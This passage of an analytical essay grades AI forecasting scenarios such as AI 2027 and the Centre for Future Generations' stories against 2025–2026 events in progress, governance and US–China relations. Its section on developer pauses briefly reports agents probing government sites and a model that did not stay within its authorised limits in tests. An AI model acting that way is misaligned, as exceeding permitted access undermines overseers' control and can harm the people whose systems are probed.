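For each numerical prediction, the group estimated a multiplier, where 1 meant that events were on schedule and 0.5 meant that they were moving half as fast. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. Its rise to $500 billion took about six months rather than the predicted two or so, giving a multiplier of roughly a third.

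The group then combined the results by category, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected equal weighting because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less central to the pace of AI progress.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The scenario appeared about 21 months before the start of 2027. At the slower pace, that interval becomes about 32 months (21 / 0.65), so the advance would begin in December 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the group moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

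In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may have come about because the group stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the disappointing coding test, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore does not prove that AI progress sped up. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

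The group graded its own predictions in public, which is better than no grading, and published its calculations in a spreadsheet. But it also chose which predictions to count and what to compare them with. For example, the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in a graph that the group had published and that contained an error. Either figure is defensible, but they give very different impressions of the forecast.

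The hardest measure to grade is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's experiment with programmers found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down, while Anthropic's staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. The group scored this measure at 17%, and explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. One reader of the February grading thought the data were too scarce and subjective to support a precise score.

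An outsider has graded a similar forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027 and a formal US government project to build it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. One of the open predictions was the government project, which had not appeared. The grader also stated what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standards later.

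### The scenario's governments

The grades for *AI 2027* mostly concern technology and business. The scenario's main prediction about government action by mid-2026 was that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The August update concludes that this has not happened and calls that part more of a miss. Neither grading includes a clearly correct prediction about what a government would do.

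The Slovenian newspaper Delo describes a much less unified China in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). It reports that several bodies share supervision of AI, including the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries and the main planning commission. Beijing has no central agency for AI safety, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of powerful models, not to merge the laboratories.

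Delo's account also differs from *Intelligence Rising*, in which the Chinese company and government usually acted as one team. Two players who can talk across a table can cooperate more easily than half a dozen agencies can.

*AI 2027* did better on the balance between the two countries. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the group now estimates a gap of about four months on one index, though it suspects the true gap is larger. The scenario gave China 12% of the world's computing power, which the group still considers reasonable. But these are claims about capability, and a government with that capability could adopt many different policies.

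Two of the scenario's other claims about governments concern 2027, so they cannot be checked yet. In the scenario, China steals an American model in February 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that such theft is already happening. In August 2027 of the scenario, American diplomats show no interest in arms control. The real American and Chinese governments have already started a dialogue about AI, but they have not negotiated limits on its development, so the scenario could still be right about arms control.

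The group has also changed what it forecasts. Since August, it has assumed in its dates that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. A correct date would therefore be evidence about the technology but not about how governments respond to it.

### Wood's assembly and the Centre's plateau

In Wood's scenario, the UN holds an assembly called "AI: the people decide" in the spring of 2025. The UN did not hold this assembly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly instead established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement between countries.

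Wood also expected international meetings to avoid the subject of future AI, with delegates distracted by justice and bias. He was closer to the truth here, although the real delegates seem to have been distracted by growth instead. AI100, a long-running research project, published its first general report in five years on 10 November 2026. According to the summary in Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, international talks on AI safety have made no progress since the British summit of 2023, and the declarations have no legal force. The report also found that attention had shifted from safety to the economic benefits of AI.

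In his story, it was clear from the second half of 2025 that attempts to restrain advanced AI were likely to fail. AI100's assessment is consistent with this, but the claim is so vague that many different outcomes would be too. The second EU AI Act in his story has its last chance in 2028, so it is too early to check its failure against events.

The closest match is with an undated part of Wood's scenario, in which his coalition persuades politicians to sign pledges on independent audits and remote off-switches, but nobody enforces them. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments of AI. Developers also promised to provide ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).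 Only the signing of pledges has a parallel so far, since the signatories may still keep their promises.

"Plateau", the Centre for Future Generations' story of slowing progress, has several claims that fell due by late 2026.

- Coding agents become routine for software teams by mid-2026. This was about right. Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.
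- Investment dries up. It did not. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).
- Progress levels off. The AI Futures Project's August grades point the other way, although its members are not neutral judges.
- The trade war between the United States and China has no end in sight. In fact, the two governments had agreed to set up a board that would negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

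These misses do not discredit the Centre's set, because "Plateau" was one of five possibilities it offered. A planner can now give "Plateau" less weight. If the five had started at 20% each and events had completely ruled out "Plateau", the other four would rise to 25% each, assuming the evidence did not favour any one of them over the rest.

In "Big AI", another of the Centre's scenarios, public scepticism fades by 2026. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. The Centre left public backlash out of its core parameters. That now looks like a mistake, since Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the American elections of November 2026.

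### What governments have built

The UN bodies came out of several years of work. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. In 2024, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to more cooperation on AI.

Outside the UN, governments have continued the series of AI summits, meeting in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, and have named hosts up to 2028. But Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out that each host still largely sets the agenda and that the series has only an ad hoc secretariat. There is therefore no permanent staff to follow up on a rule agreed at one summit before the next.

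On 29 September 2026, leading American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. They promised to find and fix safety problems, but according to Delo the accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting. On 16 November, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains.

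Each of these arrangements resembles something in the scenarios, but with fewer powers.

| Arrangement | Nearest counterpart | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | An advisory panel like the IPCC | Inspectors and authority over developers |
| UN Global Dialogue | Wood's UN assembly | Power to make binding decisions |
| White House accord | MIRI's scenario of private development with little intervention | A duty to report to regulators |
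| Paris call | The pledges in Wood's June story | A timetable and penalties |
| San Francisco Declaration | RAND's coalition of democracies | Common rules and oversight |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Plan A's joint regulation, at a very early stage | Inspectors, control of chips and a limit on capability |

The match with RAND's coalition is loose because the United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, but the concern with protecting the inputs to AI is the same.

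There is no agreed international framework specifically for AGI, as the Millennium Project notes. Nobody has set up a UN agency for AGI, a network of supervised computing centres or the project's TransInstitution. The UN instead created a panel similar to the IPCC, a model that was not among the five in the project's Delphi study. A panel that only assesses evidence is much easier to create because governments give up very little.

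### The US–China alert channel

In July 2026 Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

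US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his aims on 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. As reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but did not expect the competition to end. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

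An alert channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing", because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack might retaliate. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

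The governments also need information to report. No American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have such laws. A separate White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The federal centre that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

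In Plan A, the hard problem is for two rival governments to verify what happens in each other's data centres. In 2026 neither government could be sure of learning what was happening in its own country's laboratories. A scenario that starts with international inspections therefore leaves out the earlier step of establishing domestic oversight, and a domestic reporting law might be a more useful first step than a treaty.

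The American president could veto such a law. *AI 2027* and Plan A mostly treat the US government as the president and his officials, but Wiblin describes a divided one. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and some Republican senators also want to act on AI. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override could need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

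Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass narrower measures with support from both parties. Large majorities might back better protection against model theft and stronger export controls, and possibly incident reporting and "kill switches". None of the main scenario sets depends on a dispute between Congress and the president, though such a dispute could affect whether there is any information to send through the alert channel.

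### Pauses by the developers

In *Intelligence Rising*, no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment for safety reasons, but OpenAI has since taken similar steps. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. It paused the training of its latest models again in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

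This is some evidence against the game's bleakest pattern, but the situations differ. Players who refused to wait were about to deploy radically transformative AI and expected to win by doing so. OpenAI delayed one model among many and could resume when it chose. No inspector checked the pause, and OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to join it.

The heads of the AI companies have also become more willing to talk about slowing down. Stokel-Walker reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea without helping to work out the details. Companies in the role-play games also talked about slowing down while they raced, so a stronger test would be whether a company accepts a limit it cannot lift by itself.

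Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. The RAND and British scenarios make a similar assumption. The incidents of 2026 were followed by an alert channel, voluntary promises and temporary pauses, which are much weaker than the treaty in RAND's "The Corked Bottle". Supporters of the crisis theory could reply that the incidents were not serious enough, but unless they specify in advance how serious a crisis must be, no event could count against the theory.

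### Influence on governments

The Millennium Project's best-documented influence came before it published its scenarios. On the basis of its study, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI. The council is made up of former Assembly presidents, so it can advise member states but cannot bind them. Besides Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Todorova, the panel included Lan Xue from China, José Villalobos from Costa Rica, Joon Ho Kwak from South Korea and Renan Araujo from Brazil. All of them served in a personal capacity.

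In its May 2025 report, the panel called for a General Assembly session specifically on AGI. It recommended a global observatory to track progress towards AGI, an international system for certifying safe AGI, and a UN framework convention. It also wanted governments to study whether to create a UN agency before building one, which makes its proposals more cautious than some of the Millennium Project's own.

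Three months later the Assembly established its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel could do some of the observatory's work, but this is weak evidence that Glenn's group influenced the decision, because the UN had already begun this work with its advisory body in 2023. The convention and the agency, which would have gone furthest beyond that earlier work, do not exist.

A member of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Since publishing Plan A in July, the group has proposed smaller steps that America could take by itself, such as verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power. Congress may prefer these to a joint system of regulation with China, but the hearing shows only that senators were willing to listen.

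Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios for its own planning, so officials did use them. But this adaptation, the testimony and the UN panel do not show that a scenario exercise changed a government's decision. Stronger evidence would be a record of what officials planned before the exercise, what they did afterwards, and which part of the exercise changed their minds.

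Without such a record, readers can easily give scenario writers too much credit. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August 2026, and Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" the following month. The similar wording does not show whether he took the idea from the group or both were responding to the same alarming models.

The effects of scenarios on their writers are easier to trace. The AI Futures Project changed its policy priorities while drafting one, and Alexander mentions in *Introducing Plan A* that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment the plan would need. If those organisations succeed, a future government could use the equipment without having read the scenario.
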